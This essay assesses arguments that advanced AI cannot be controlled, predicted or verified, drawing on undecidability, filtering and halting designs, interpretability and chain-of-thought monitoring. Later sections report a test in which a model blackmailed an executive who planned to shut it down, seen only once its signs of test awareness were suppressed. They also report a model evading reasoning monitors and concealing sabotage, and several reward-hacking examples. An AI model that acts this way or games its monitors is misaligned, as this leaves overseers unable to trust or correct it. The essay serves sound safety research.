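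The paper's claim became more cautious between its first version and its publication. The abstract of the 2016 version, *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, called containment impossible in principle, while the published abstract says this of "total containment". The published paper also grants that approximate methods could help, so that in the best case people would face "an arbitrarily small, yet positive, error rate" when deciding whether a machine is harmful. This concession withdraws most of what a general reader would conclude from the title, because most people would say that a containment method worked if it failed once in a trillion cases.

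But a low error rate is less reassuring against an opponent. A locksmith may be able to pick a lock in an afternoon even if only one in a million random keys would open it. An AI trying to get past a checker would search for programs that the checker gets wrong, and the average error rate over all programs is a poor guide to how long that search would take.

Alfonseca and colleagues also ask why people trust ordinary software. Nobody has proved that opening a phone app won't set off a chain of events that ends in nuclear war, yet people open apps every day, confident that it won't. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that this practical confidence carries over to a superintelligence, which could adapt in unexpected ways. The doubt is reasonable, but it is about evidence and experience, and computability theory adds nothing to it.

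Their example of how hard prediction can be is the busy beaver, the program of a given size that writes the most symbols before it stops. The 2016 version described a machine with only five internal states that ran for 47,176,870 steps and wrote 4,098 symbols. Nobody had yet proved whether about forty other machines of that size would ever stop. Since mathematicians had been unable to predict what machines this small would do, people seemed to have little hope of predicting a superintelligence.

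In 2024 an online group, many of them amateurs, worked out whether each remaining five-state machine halts, confirmed the record and had a computer check the proof. No algorithm can settle this question for machines of every size, but people found an argument for each machine they needed to settle. The work took decades, even though these programs are far simpler than a pocket calculator's.

Alfonseca and colleagues also use Rice's theorem to argue that people may not know when superintelligence has arrived, because no algorithm can tell which programs are intelligent. But people can tell that a chess program plays well by watching it beat a grandmaster, even though the same reasoning would imply that nobody could know this. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) disputes their use of the theorem, arguing that it does not, in general, settle whether a machine has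 a trait such as being contained or moral.

### Why "no perfect checker" does not mean "no safe design"

Yampolskiy writes in his 2024 book, as quoted by Courthouse News, that people may be unable to find a safe design for a superintelligence because "no such design is possible, it doesn't exist". His publisher's announcement, *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled*, includes the same words and the weaker claim that nobody has found evidence that control is possible.

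The theorems on halting and harm show that every checker gets some program wrong. They do not support Yampolskiy's stronger claim, which requires showing that every superintelligent program is unsafe. CSER compares the situation to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or refute every statement, but schoolchildren still learn a proof of Pythagoras' theorem. Engineers can likewise prove things about particular programs, and CSER mentions an operating system whose correct implementation researchers have formally verified.

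Rice's theorem even counts against Yampolskiy's sentence, because it applies to a property only if some programs have it and others don't. If no superintelligence could be safe, a one-line program that always answered "unsafe" would be right about every superintelligence, so their safety would be decidable. Anyone who claims that it is undecidable therefore has to accept that safe superintelligences are possible. People may never find or recognise them, but undecidability can't make them impossible.

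That leaves the sentence unproven. Yampolskiy himself quotes Yudkowsky's warning that calling friendly AI impossible is a claim about every possible design, so a single counterexample would refute it.

Yampolskiy knows that the theorems have this limit. He writes that Alfonseca and colleagues proved their result "only for arbitrary programs". He also quotes Stuart Russell, who says that people would have almost no chance of controlling a superintelligence that arrived from outer space, but that this is fortunately not their task, because they can decide what to build. Yampolskiy accepts this in theory and replies that it won't happen in practice. His reply is a calculation. About 10,000 people attend a leading machine-learning conference, and perhaps 100 of them go to its workshop on safety. If each safety researcher is ten times as productive as other researchers, they count as 1,000 people,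 and

1,000 / (1,000 + 10,000) ≈ 9%.

He concludes that the first AGI has at most a 9 per cent chance of being designed for safety from the start, and that people have a 91 per cent chance of facing "an arbitrary AI".

Attendance at a workshop is a poor guide to who will build the first AGI, since very few organisations can afford to train the largest models. The calculation also uses "arbitrary" in a different sense from Rice's theorem, which is about a checker that must work for every possible program. A model built by careless engineers is still one particular program. It may be extremely hard to analyse, but Rice's theorem does not show that it is. Even if Yampolskiy's numbers were right, he would have estimated how likely developers are to neglect safety, and an event with a 9 per cent chance is not impossible.

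### Theorems from other fields

Yampolskiy also collects limits from thirteen fields, from control theory and economics to astronomy. He reasons that if controlling AI requires solving a smaller problem that nobody can solve, then nobody can control AI. This reasoning is valid, and Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem in the same way. But he would have to show for each field that controlling AI requires solving the unsolvable problem, and he mostly just quotes the result. He warns readers that he was "forced to cherry-pick quotes", yet he claims that a solution to the control problem would prove several established results wrong.

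For example, he cites Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's theorem about regulators, which are devices that keep a system in a desired state. They proved that a regulator that is as successful and simple as possible must be a model of the system it regulates. Yampolskiy infers that people can't control a superintelligence because they can't model one. But *Impossibility Results in AI*, the survey he wrote with Brcic, notes that the theorem covers only optimal regulators and that a regulator can be good enough without being optimal. A basic thermostat, for instance, can keep a house comfortable without a model of the house or the weather.

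He cites a result from physics by David Wolpert, that no two distinguishable devices can control each other. This rules out mutual control, but people can control an AI without it also controlling them. He also cites a proof from research on fairness about software that classifies people, such as a program that predicts who will repay a loan. Unless the software makes no mistakes or the groups repay at the same rate, it cannot have equal rates of both kinds of error across groups and also give its predictions the same meaning for each group. A bank must therefore choose between these kinds of fairness, but it can still change its software or switch it off. Some of his other evidence is not mathematical, such as an engineer's remark that anything that can fail will fail, and a warning that nobody could be certain of removing malicious content from an alien message.

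The survey makes more careful claims than the paper. Brcic and Yampolskiy list more than forty impossibility results and mark whether each has a proof, as Rice's theorem and the halting problem do. They mark the uncontrollability of AI as proven, but not rigorously, and only "under degenerate conditions". The proof relies on the order "Disobey!", and they point out that it covers only explicit control and would apply equally to people, even to a person's control of herself. They call for more research on other kinds of control. They also mark the claim that people cannot interrupt an intelligent agent as unproven.

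Some of the listed theorems no longer hold when their assumptions change. According to one, designers cannot, in general, protect a learning system from errors in the reward signal that trains it. Brcic and Yampolskiy note that, under some simplifying assumptions, designers can avoid the problem if they cross-check the rewards enough.

In a 2021 survey, Yampolskiy and his co-authors conclude that nobody can prove AI to be 100 per cent safe, partly because people don't know the basic laws of the physical world with certainty, but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable". They then ask how high the probability would have to be, and compare the question to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite loss should outweigh everything else. The survey leaves open whether people can control advanced AI in the ordinary sense, but in his book three years later Yampolskiy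 wrote that no safe design exists.

### Machines that halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues, computer scientists at the Instituto Tecnológico de Aeronáutica in Brazil, accept the theorems but draw the opposite conclusion in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024). They argue that developers should build AI from parts already proved safe, instead of building a system first and then trying to prove it safe. They published a later version in 2025 as *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*.

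The argument starts from the assumption that somebody has written a judge, a program J(i, o) that takes an input i and an AI's output o and answers whether the output is acceptable. An AI is aligned if J accepts its output for every input. Whether an arbitrary AI is aligned in this sense is undecidable, for the same reason that the program Halts cannot exist. If a program could verify any AI, an opponent could build an AI that ran the verifier on its own code and then did the opposite of what the verifier predicted.

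But developers don't have to choose an arbitrary AI. They can start with a few components that provably have some property and combine them only in ways that provably preserve it. Every system they build this way will have the property, and there are infinitely many such systems. For example, one layer of a neural network performs a fixed number of simple steps, such as additions and multiplications, so it always finishes, and so does a network made of a hundred such layers.

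A tester can completely check an AI that always finishes and takes inputs of a fixed length. If the input has L bits, there are 2^L possible inputs, and the tester can run the AI on each one and pass every output to the judge. Alignment is therefore decidable for such a system. But the method is hopeless in practice because there are far too many inputs to test. A message of 100 characters takes up about 800 bits, and 2^800 is roughly 7 × 10^240, while the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms.

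Melo and colleagues therefore suggest checking each output as the AI produces it. The system passes on any output the judge accepts and replaces any other with a harmless answer that the judge is known to accept. Nobody needs to understand the network or test it on every input. In their simple example, a program estimates the probability that a picture shows a cat. If the network produces 1.3, which can't be a probability, a final step cuts it to 1. The filter makes the system slower and sometimes less accurate, but it guarantees that every output meets the judge's standard.

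The guarantee can fail when a program runs the AI in a loop. A language model produces text one piece at a time until it generates an end marker, which might never happen, so developers set a maximum length. An AI agent adds another loop, in which a program repeatedly calls the model, carries out the actions it outputs and gives it the results. Even if every call finishes, the agent may run forever. The judge also approves only single outputs, but a series of acceptable steps can add up to something unacceptable.

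So the team propose a halting constraint. A counter or equivalent mechanism inside the model would force the agent, after a limited number of steps, into a final state that it could never leave. They suggest a limit of about 2^80 steps, which a computer performing a billion billion steps a second would reach in two weeks. There should be few enough final states, perhaps 32, for human specialists to examine each one. Designers could also penalise the AI for running too long, with a penalty larger than any reward it could earn by continuing.

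Turing's theorem strictly applies only to idealised machines with unlimited memory. A real computer with M bits of memory can be in at most 2^M different states, so if it receives no new input and runs for more than 2^M steps, it must have returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself for ever. Halting is therefore decidable for every computer that anyone has built. But for a machine with a million bits of memory, a tiny amount by modern standards, 2^M has about 300,000 digits. Melo and colleagues add that the computer doing the checking would have to be much larger than the one it checked, and a still larger computer would have to check that one. Finite memory therefore doesn't make prediction any easier, which is why they want the constraint to set a limit that people could actually reach.

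They acknowledge that a system that stops on time is not necessarily safe. It could open the floodgates within a few minutes, or start a copy of itself on another computer before its own time ran out, and the copy might have no counter. They write that halting only makes the alignment problem decidable and does not solve it, so "resolve" in the later title overstates the result. Still, the paper answers the claim that undecidability makes safe AI impossible, because its filter is a simple example of a design that meets a stated safety condition every time, whatever the network inside it does.

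### Where the difficulty goes

People who doubt that control is possible still have good replies, though none of them depends on undecidability.

The most serious problem is that nobody has written the judge. Melo and colleagues assume it exists and call defining it the main practical difficulty. Alfonseca and colleagues make a similar assumption when they treat "harms humans" as a precise condition. For a cat detector, the judge only has to check that a number lies between 0 and 1. For an AI that advises a finance ministry, it would have to predict how a tax change will affect millions of people and decide whether the result is good. If the AI writes software, the judge would have to decide whether that software is harmful, which is again the problem that no program can solve in general. The judge could reject all code it can't clear, but then the AI would be less useful to programmers.

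This does not prove that nobody could ever specify harm well enough. *Impossibility Results in AI* lists as an unproven conjecture the thesis that no set of rules can capture morality. Engineers can also state some limits precisely without a complete theory of harm. A hospital can require that a pump never exceed a certain dose, which rules out one way of killing a patient but leaves many others.

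A second reply is that a proof of safety covers only the program that was checked, and an AI that rewrites its code or keeps learning may soon be a different program. Designers could require the AI to prove that each change is safe before making it, but a theorem by Martin Löb limits this approach. It implies that a consistent formal system cannot, in general, prove that everything it proves is true. An AI that reasons within such a system therefore can't approve a successor merely because the successor follows the same rules of reasoning. Yampolskiy quotes a warning that this may make it impossible for an AI to prove that the next generation will be safe.

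Löb's theorem rules out one kind of blanket trust but leaves room for more limited arrangements. In a drug pump controlled by an AI, for example, the dose limit could sit in a separate component that the AI cannot change. The AI could then rewrite the rest of its software every night and still be unable to exceed the limit. This works when all the dangerous actions pass through a few points that engineers can guard. It works badly for an AI whose main output is advice, because the harm occurs when people act on the advice, outside any point the engineers guard.

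Alfonseca and colleagues argue that restricting an AI's design would make it less useful. They accept that engineers have verified programs in areas such as train scheduling, but say these methods cover only narrow classes of programs and inputs. They think a superintelligence would have to take in the state of the whole world to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change. This confuses the range of inputs with the range of possible actions. A system could read every medical journal and still be able only to propose molecules for chemists to test. But they are right that such a system would be less useful than one that could also run the laboratory, and the more usefulness a restriction takes away, the more tempted people will be to remove it. CSER also grants that complex programs may be unpredictable in practice and calls this a great potential source of risk.

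### Later results on alignment

More recent formal work asks how much alignment would cost and what testing can establish. Nayebi (2025), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, treats alignment as a problem of reaching agreement. He builds on a result that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson published in 2005. Suppose two people start from the same assumptions, learn different facts, and want to agree on a quantity between 0 and 1, such as the probability of rain. Aaronson showed that honest messages can bring their estimates within ε of each other, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, after a number of messages of the order of

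1 / (δε²).

For ε = δ = 0.1, this is about a thousand messages, however many facts each of them knows.

Nayebi extends the problem to many agents, both people and AI systems, who have to agree on many objectives. He proves that the minimum communication they need rises with the number of agents and objectives, however intelligent they are. This supports the pessimists against anyone who hopes to give an AI all human values at once. But he also constructs procedures that reach agreement, and he recommends concentrating on fewer objectives, which lowers the minimum. His result therefore supports limited aims, such as a short list of forbidden acts, more than it supports giving up on control.

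Marcus Arvan, the philosopher who endorsed Yampolskiy's book, makes a more sweeping claim in his Scientific American article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*. He says he has proved that nobody can know whether a language model has learned a misaligned version of its goals until it misbehaves. He argues that safety testing can only create the illusion that developers have solved the problem.

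He argues that any finite set of observations fits infinitely many rules. Suppose a machine returns 2, 4 and 6 for the inputs 1, 2 and 3. It may be doubling its input, but it may also be computing

2n + c(n − 1)(n − 2)(n − 3)

for any number c. The extra term is zero for all three inputs that somebody has tested. For the input 4, the machine returns 8 if c is 0, but 608 if c is 100. More tests would rule out some formulas and leave infinitely many others. In the same way, a model that has behaved well in a million tests might have learned to behave well only in situations like those tests.

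This is true, and philosophers have long known it. It is also true of bridges, medicines and the law of gravity. People rely on these because they have reasons to think some rules are more likely than others, and because they can often examine how a thing works as well as what it has done. Arvan's argument shows that tests alone can't provide certainty. To show that they provide only an illusion, he would need to establish that the harmful rules are about as likely as the harmless ones, or that a model can recognise tests and behave differently in them. Either claim depends on facts about models that a proof about finite data can't supply.

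His argument also allows that a model may be aligned even if no one can know that it is. It concerns alignment rather than control. The subtitle of the journal article presenting his proof describes controlling misaligned language models as the best anyone can hope for. That view is gloomy, but it still assumes that people may be able to control a system whose goals they cannot trust.

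## The claim that AI cannot be predicted, explained or verified

In his 2024 book, Yampolskiy argues that people can't perfectly predict what an advanced AI will do, understand why it did something, or prove that it stays within limits. He had argued each point in an earlier paper. People who don't trust a system's goals can still try to do these things. How much it matters for control that they can't do them perfectly depends on how much they need to know about a system to control it.

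### One chess game, three questions

When a chess program plays someone much weaker, nobody in the room can predict its next move. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) defines unpredictability as people's inability to "precisely and consistently predict" the specific actions a system will take to reach its goals, even if they know the goals.

Yet anyone can predict that the program will win. Under the Elo rating system, a player rated *d* points above an opponent has an expected score of

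1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a lead of 800 points this comes to 0.99, and the formula uses no information about the moves. Yampolskiy's own example is Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Its developers didn't know what it would play on each turn, only that it would try to win. They couldn't be sure of the result either, since Deep Blue had lost to Kasparov the year before.

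Suppose the program gives up its queen, and a spectator asks why. In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) calls a decision unexplainable if no explanation of it can be both completely accurate and comprehensible, and incomprehensible if no human could completely understand any fully accurate explanation of it. He suggests that a program could justify the sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. But a complete demonstration has to answer every defence. If the opponent has three legal replies on each of 11 turns, there are 3^11 = 177,147 lines of play. The spectator won't read them all, but she may well understand the simpler explanation that the king can't escape the corner.

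A short program could check all those lines in moments, but then somebody has to trust that program. Verifying software means proving that it meets a written specification. Yampolskiy (2016) argues in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* that no such proof can give complete certainty, because the person or program checking it may also be wrong. Still, an engineer who doesn't know which legal move the chess program will choose, or why, could prove that it never makes an illegal one.

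### Foreseeing a smarter agent

Yampolskiy offers a short proof that nobody can predict a superintelligence. If a person could accurately predict its decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, so she would be as smart as it is. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so she can't predict it.

For chess this is roughly right, since anyone who could foresee all of a champion's moves in time to use them could play like a champion. But the proof shows only that people cannot predict every decision, which would be true even if they failed to predict just one. A beginner can predict a champion's move when only one is legal. Similarly, people might be unable to foresee most of what a superintelligence does and still know that it will stop when they tell it to.

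The proof also assumes that the person makes the prediction unaided. An operator can learn a chess program's next move in advance by running an identical copy with the same settings and position, without becoming any better at chess. This is harder with an AI that acts in the world, because the copy would need the same inputs, which the operator may not have yet.

Yampolskiy's stronger point is that there are infinitely many ways to reach any goal, and most of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. A chess program's surprises are harmless because it can only move pieces on a board. But an AI asked to shorten a hospital's waiting list might schedule operations more efficiently, or it might delete patients' names. A manager who predicts only that the list will get shorter can't tell which. Predicting that an AI will succeed also doesn't reassure people who don't share its goal, such as the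 chess program's opponent.

Some things about advanced AI remain predictable. Yampolskiy cites contributors to Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, who argue that even an arbitrarily smart agent couldn't turn lead into gold with ordinary chemical reagents. Bostrom suggests that people could predict a superintelligence's broad aims from its builders' values, which assumes that the builders succeed in giving it those values. Although Yampolskiy's book calls AI "unpredictable" in its title, he concludes that people can still aim for safer AI because they can make some predictions about the systems they design.

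### Complete explanations and useful ones

Yampolskiy's main example of an unexplainable decision is a neural network's approval or rejection of a loan, based on a hundred facts about the applicant. If the bank gave her the whole network, she would learn nothing from it. If it named only the one or two most important facts, it would leave out the rest, which also affected the decision.

The short explanation could be misleading. Suppose, for simplicity, that the network adds up points and approves any applicant with a positive total. Her income adds 3 points and her savings add 2, but the other 98 facts each subtract 0.06, or 5.88 altogether. Her total is −0.88, so the bank rejects her, even though the two most important facts were both in her favour.

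But the bank could instead tell her that she would have got the loan if she had asked for £5,000 less. This explanation leaves out nearly everything about the network, but it may be exactly true, a clerk can check it by running the application again, and she can act on it. Yampolskiy writes that a non-trivial explanation "can't be both accurate and understandable", but that holds only if "accurate" means "complete".

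He supports the claim with a theorem about data compression. There are 2^*N* strings of *N* bits but only 2^*N* − 1 shorter strings, so no method can shorten every string without losing information. He argues that, similarly, some decisions can have no explanation shorter than the full model and its data. The counting is correct, but the theorem only guarantees that some strings can't be shortened, and most files contain patterns that make them compressible. An explanation also needs only the information relevant to the question. For example, an explanation of why a car braked can mention the cyclist ahead without listing the value of every pixel in the camera image.

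Yampolskiy considers limiting an AI to decisions it can explain, but he discourages this because the AI might miss better ones. Many people would accept somewhat less accurate decisions from a court or a bank if they could challenge them. His objection also fits poorly with his advice elsewhere to give up some capability in return for control.

Yampolskiy's argument about incomprehensibility is harder to answer. He compares people listening to a superintelligence with a five-year-old who asks where babies come from. The child can't tell whether a simplified but roughly true story about a seed and an egg is better than a false one about a stork. An AI that understood its listeners well could give them a false explanation that they found convincing. In the publisher's announcement, which Neuroscience News ran as *Can AI Be Controlled?*, he warns that people who get used to accepting answers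 without explanations won't notice when the answers become wrong or manipulative. They would still notice a wrong forecast of tomorrow's weather, but they would have much more trouble spotting a mistake in a pension reform whose effects take thirty years to appear.

### Who checks the checker

Yampolskiy's case against verification begins with the problem that every verifier must also be verified. A mathematician who checks a proof may make a mistake, and so may a colleague who checks her work. Replacing them with software doesn't help, because someone has to verify the software. The chain usually ends with a single person, whom nobody knows how to verify. Yampolskiy concludes that more checking can raise the probability that a proof is correct but never make it certain.

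This is true, but it applies to all knowledge, including school arithmetic. Extra checks can also reduce doubt quickly. If three checkers each miss one error in a hundred, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only one error in a million. Yampolskiy accepts something similar when he writes that probabilistic methods should provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for".

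The calculation fails if the checkers tend to make the same mistakes. Three AI models that learned from similar data may all overlook the same flaw, and a thousand more like them wouldn't help much. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues more generally, from Rice's theorem, that people who use one AGI to supervise another face the same unanswerable question about the supervisor, however many supervisors they add. It also argues that a weaker supervisor will miss some of the changes that the AGI could make to itself. Both problems are worst for systems that are free to rewrite themselves, and developers don't have to give a system that freedom.

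Yampolskiy also argues that AI is unverifiable because it can serve as a verifier, and he has already shown that verifiers can't be verified. The same reasoning would make a pocket calculator unverifiable, since people use it to check sums, so the argument isn't specific to AI.

His remaining argument is that a proof covers only what engineers have specified, and AI systems operate in places nobody can fully describe. Seshia and colleagues, whom he quotes, say that it may be impossible even to identify which features of the environment to model. For a self-driving car, engineers might prove that the brakes engage within a tenth of a second whenever the software detects a pedestrian. They can't prove that it will detect every pedestrian, because nobody has a mathematical definition of a pedestrian that covers, for example, a child in a dinosaur costume. They have to test the detection instead,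 and testing leaves some doubt. Adding more checkers doesn't solve this problem, which is more practical than the regress.

### How much knowledge control requires

Controlling something often requires predicting its limits but not its choices. An engineer who designs a lift needs to know that it won't move with its doors open, that it will stop if the cable breaks, and that an alarm will sound if something goes wrong, but she doesn't need to know which floors people will visit. An operator of an AI system likewise needs to know that it can't do certain things, that she will notice trouble in time, and that the stop command will work. She doesn't need to predict every action, but she does need to have thought of the right limits.

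Statistical knowledge can also be enough. An insurer can't predict which houses will burn down, but if it covers 10,000 houses, each with a 1 in 500 chance of burning this year, it can expect about 20 fires and will rarely see more than 30. Companies could budget for many AI errors, such as mistakes in translated emails, in the same way.

The insurer's estimate depends on the fires being independent, so it would not hold if a wildfire destroyed a whole town. Copies of an AI model are more like houses in the path of a wildfire, because they share the same parameters and an input that makes one copy fail will probably make the others fail too.

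Rare disasters are also hard to measure. To be 95 per cent confident that a system fails less than once in *n* uses, testers need about 3*n* trials without a failure. For a failure rate below one in a million, they need about three million such trials, under conditions like those of real use. If a failure could kill everyone, one in a million may still be too high, and nobody can learn the rate by waiting for failures.

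Both calculations also fail if a system can recognise a test and behave differently afterwards. To rule this out, testers need evidence about how the system reaches its decisions, even if they never get the complete explanation Yampolskiy asks for.

### Reading a model's internal activity

Interpretability research tries to provide such evidence by working out what a trained model computes. In July 2026, researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a new method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). The method measures which words a model's internal activity makes it more likely to write, now or later, even if it never writes them.

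A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer it has a long list of numbers for every position in the text, and the list after the final layer determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues calculate how a tiny change to the numbers at one layer would change the final ones, and average the result over many positions and a thousand texts:

*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final,*t*′ / ∂*h*_ℓ,*t*

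Here *h*_ℓ,*t* is the list at layer ℓ and position *t*, and *t*′ is the same position or a later one. Multiplying a new list by *J*_ℓ and converting the result into a score for each word gives a readable ranking of words. The researchers call this tool the Jacobian lens because a table of derivatives like *J*_ℓ is called a Jacobian.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) then tested whether the model uses the patterns that the lens finds. When Claude was given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens found an active pattern for "spider", although the word appeared in neither the sentence nor the answer. Replacing that pattern with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Replacing the pattern for "France" with the one for "China" changed Claude's answers about the country's capital, language, continent and currency.

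The researchers also applied the method to a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and finds information it could use to blackmail an executive who plans to shut it down. The model never resorted to blackmail in the original test. But the patterns for "fake" and "fictional" were active before it had written anything. When the researchers removed such patterns, the model sometimes threatened blackmail. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on signs that the situation was staged.

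This result supports Yampolskiy's doubts about prediction, because people who had seen only the model's good behaviour would have been too confident about what it would do elsewhere. But it also counts against him, because the researchers found the problem with a very incomplete explanation, a short list of words. People can therefore learn important things about a model long before they understand all of it.

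Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that their method is enough to monitor alignment. The patterns it reads make up less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and some of the lists it produces make no sense to the researchers. The method can name only concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. It may also miss well-practised behaviour, since the model can continue a Spanish passage in Spanish even after researchers replace its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". For the same reason, the method might miss a harmful habit that training had reinforced often enough.

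*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments that Anthropic invited from outside experts. One of them, Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model anyone can download. The evidence for them therefore doesn't come only from Anthropic or from Claude. Nanda expects the lens to be useful for suggesting what might be wrong with a model, but he expects false alarms and doesn't think it will reliably flag everything important. He is less sure about the experiments on test awareness, because removing the pattern for "fake" may just make the model less likely to write such words, which could itself change what it writes next. He thinks there is probably a real effect as well.

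### Reading what a model writes

Developers also monitor models in a simpler way, by having a second model read their chain of thought for signs of misconduct. A chain of thought is the reasoning that many recent models write out before they answer. In mid-2025, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper describing this method as valuable but "fragile", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*.

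On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and reported that its reasoning was harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests in which a monitor answered questions about what Astra had done, such as whether a hint had influenced its answer. The monitor saw only the written reasoning, only the actions and final answers, or everything. OpenAI scored the monitor by g-mean², which multiplies the share of cases with the behaviour that it caught by the share of cases without the behaviour that it cleared. A monitor that catches 80 per cent and clears 90 per cent scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores 0.

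Monitors that saw only the reasoning scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, though the gap narrowed as the reasoning got longer. Monitors that saw everything also generally scored lower on Astra. OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra writing shorter reasoning, and sometimes almost none. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but part of the improvement came from a test in which Astra was worse at hiding what it had done.

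OpenAI also measured whether models could control how they write their reasoning, for example by following an instruction to use only lowercase letters. Developers want low scores because a model that can't adjust its reasoning on request probably can't disguise it either. For reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or fragments of words), Astra succeeded 60.9 per cent of the time, Sol 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking 1.7 per cent.

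These figures measure an ability and do not show that Astra normally hides anything. Most of the evidence that it can evade monitors comes from tests in which OpenAI told it to, although OpenAI also saw some attempts when Astra merely knew it was being monitored. Monitors that could see its actions caught sabotage much more often than those that read only its reasoning. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could use unrelated text to conceal reasoning it needed for a task, so the risk may be limited mainly to tasks that need little written reasoning. That limit may not last, because models can do more and more without writing anything down. Nanda expects the same trend and doubts that this kind of monitoring will work forever.

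OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is nevertheless better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. Astra may have misbehaved less, but a model that is harder to monitor could also receive fewer flags because monitors miss more. A week after the release, OpenAI revised the system card to say that readers should interpret the absence of observed failures alongside the limits of its monitoring.

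The tests show that one useful monitoring method got worse from one model to the next, but Yampolskiy's argument would require evidence that monitoring must fail. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that the method will very probably stop working within a year. OpenAI says it won't accept a decline beyond some limit without new ways to show that its models are aligned, and it is studying methods that read internal activity instead of text.

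Developers' choices could make this easier or harder. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) says safety experts are alarmed that Astra uses a looped design, which runs text through the same layers repeatedly and so lets a model do more work without writing it down. OpenAI says it is quite confident that the design did not cause the rise in Astra's control over its reasoning. The experts were more worried that other companies would take the design further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged the company to lead work on an industry standard for keeping reasoning readable. Nanda thinks tools like the Jacobian lens could become even more useful for models that reason without words, but he doesn't know how well they would work on a model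 trained extensively to reason that way.

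## What AI failures so far show about future control

Yampolskiy and Barrat also argue from experience. AI systems already fail in ways their makers did not intend, and both writers argue that more capable systems will fail in worse ways, until one fails so badly that nobody can recover. This argument is inductive, so it does not require a theorem, but it does require a fair record of past cases and a reason to think that future ones will be similar.

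### Yampolskiy's list of accidents

The chapter on accidents in Yampolskiy's 2024 book has nearly the same headings as his earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, 2016). The co-author, "M. S. Spellchecker" of Microsoft, is evidently a joke. The paper lists 16 failures, beginning in 1959. In one from 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported a nuclear attack. In 2011, a voice assistant told to "call me an ambulance" began to address its user as Ambulance. In 2015, image-tagging software labelled black people as gorillas, and in 2016 a self-driving car had a fatal accident.

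Yampolskiy generalises that "An AI designed to do X will eventually fail to do X". He predicts that failures will become more frequent and more serious in proportion to AI systems' capabilities, so a mistake by a sufficiently capable system could affect everyone.

He also says some of these failures arise when designers reward something that usually accompanies what they want, and the system learns to collect the reward without doing the job. One program meant to ride a bicycle to a target rode in circles around it. Another, rewarded for possession of a football, touched the ball again and again. A third paused a video game to avoid losing.

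Yampolskiy's list leaves out ordinary software bugs and failures with deliberate causes, such as hacking, and includes only the first case of each kind of failure. He says the resulting timeline has an exponential trend. But ten of the 16 entries date from 2016, the year of the paper, or the year before. He thanks his Facebook and Twitter contacts for supplying examples, and people asked for examples of AI failures will mostly remember recent ones. Mind Matters' *AI Will Fail, Like Everything Else, Eventually* (2020) has a later version of the list with 20 entries, none from after 2016. In an interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Roman Yampolskiy*, Yampolskiy said he had stopped collecting failures because there were too many.

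### Failures per use

Even a complete list of failures would not show whether AI was becoming less safe, because it would leave out the times people used AI without a failure. Suppose AI systems fail 100 times in a million uses one year, and 1,000 times in a hundred million uses a few years later. Failures would have risen tenfold even though the failure rate had fallen by 90%. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), which Yampolskiy co-wrote, links the rise in accidents to AI's growing "capability and ubiquity", and wider use alone could produce that rise.

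Better records have not yet solved this problem. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2021) introduced the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI caused or nearly caused real-world harm. McGregor wrote that existing lists were not comprehensive and that researchers struggled to show, for example, how the rate of incidents involving policing was changing. His database collects published reports, including 18 on the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and he treats the number of reports partly as a measure of public interest.

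The severity of a failure can be just as hard to establish. Yampolskiy lists the stock-market "flash crash" of May 2010 as a trillion-dollar failure, while Barrat writes that it cost investors tens of millions of dollars. Shares briefly lost about a trillion dollars in value and recovered most of it the same afternoon, so the size of the failure depends on whether one counts the temporary loss.

The list also mixes failures of skill with failures of control. One entry for 2016 is AlphaGo's loss of a game of Go to one of the world's best players, whom it beat in the other four games of their match. Mistakes like this become rarer as systems get better. The bicycle program was skilled enough to collect its reward, but its designers had rewarded the wrong thing. A more capable system might find more such loopholes and exploit them in ways that are harder to notice. Only failures like the bicycle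 program's are good evidence for Yampolskiy's conclusion, and they make up a small part of his list.

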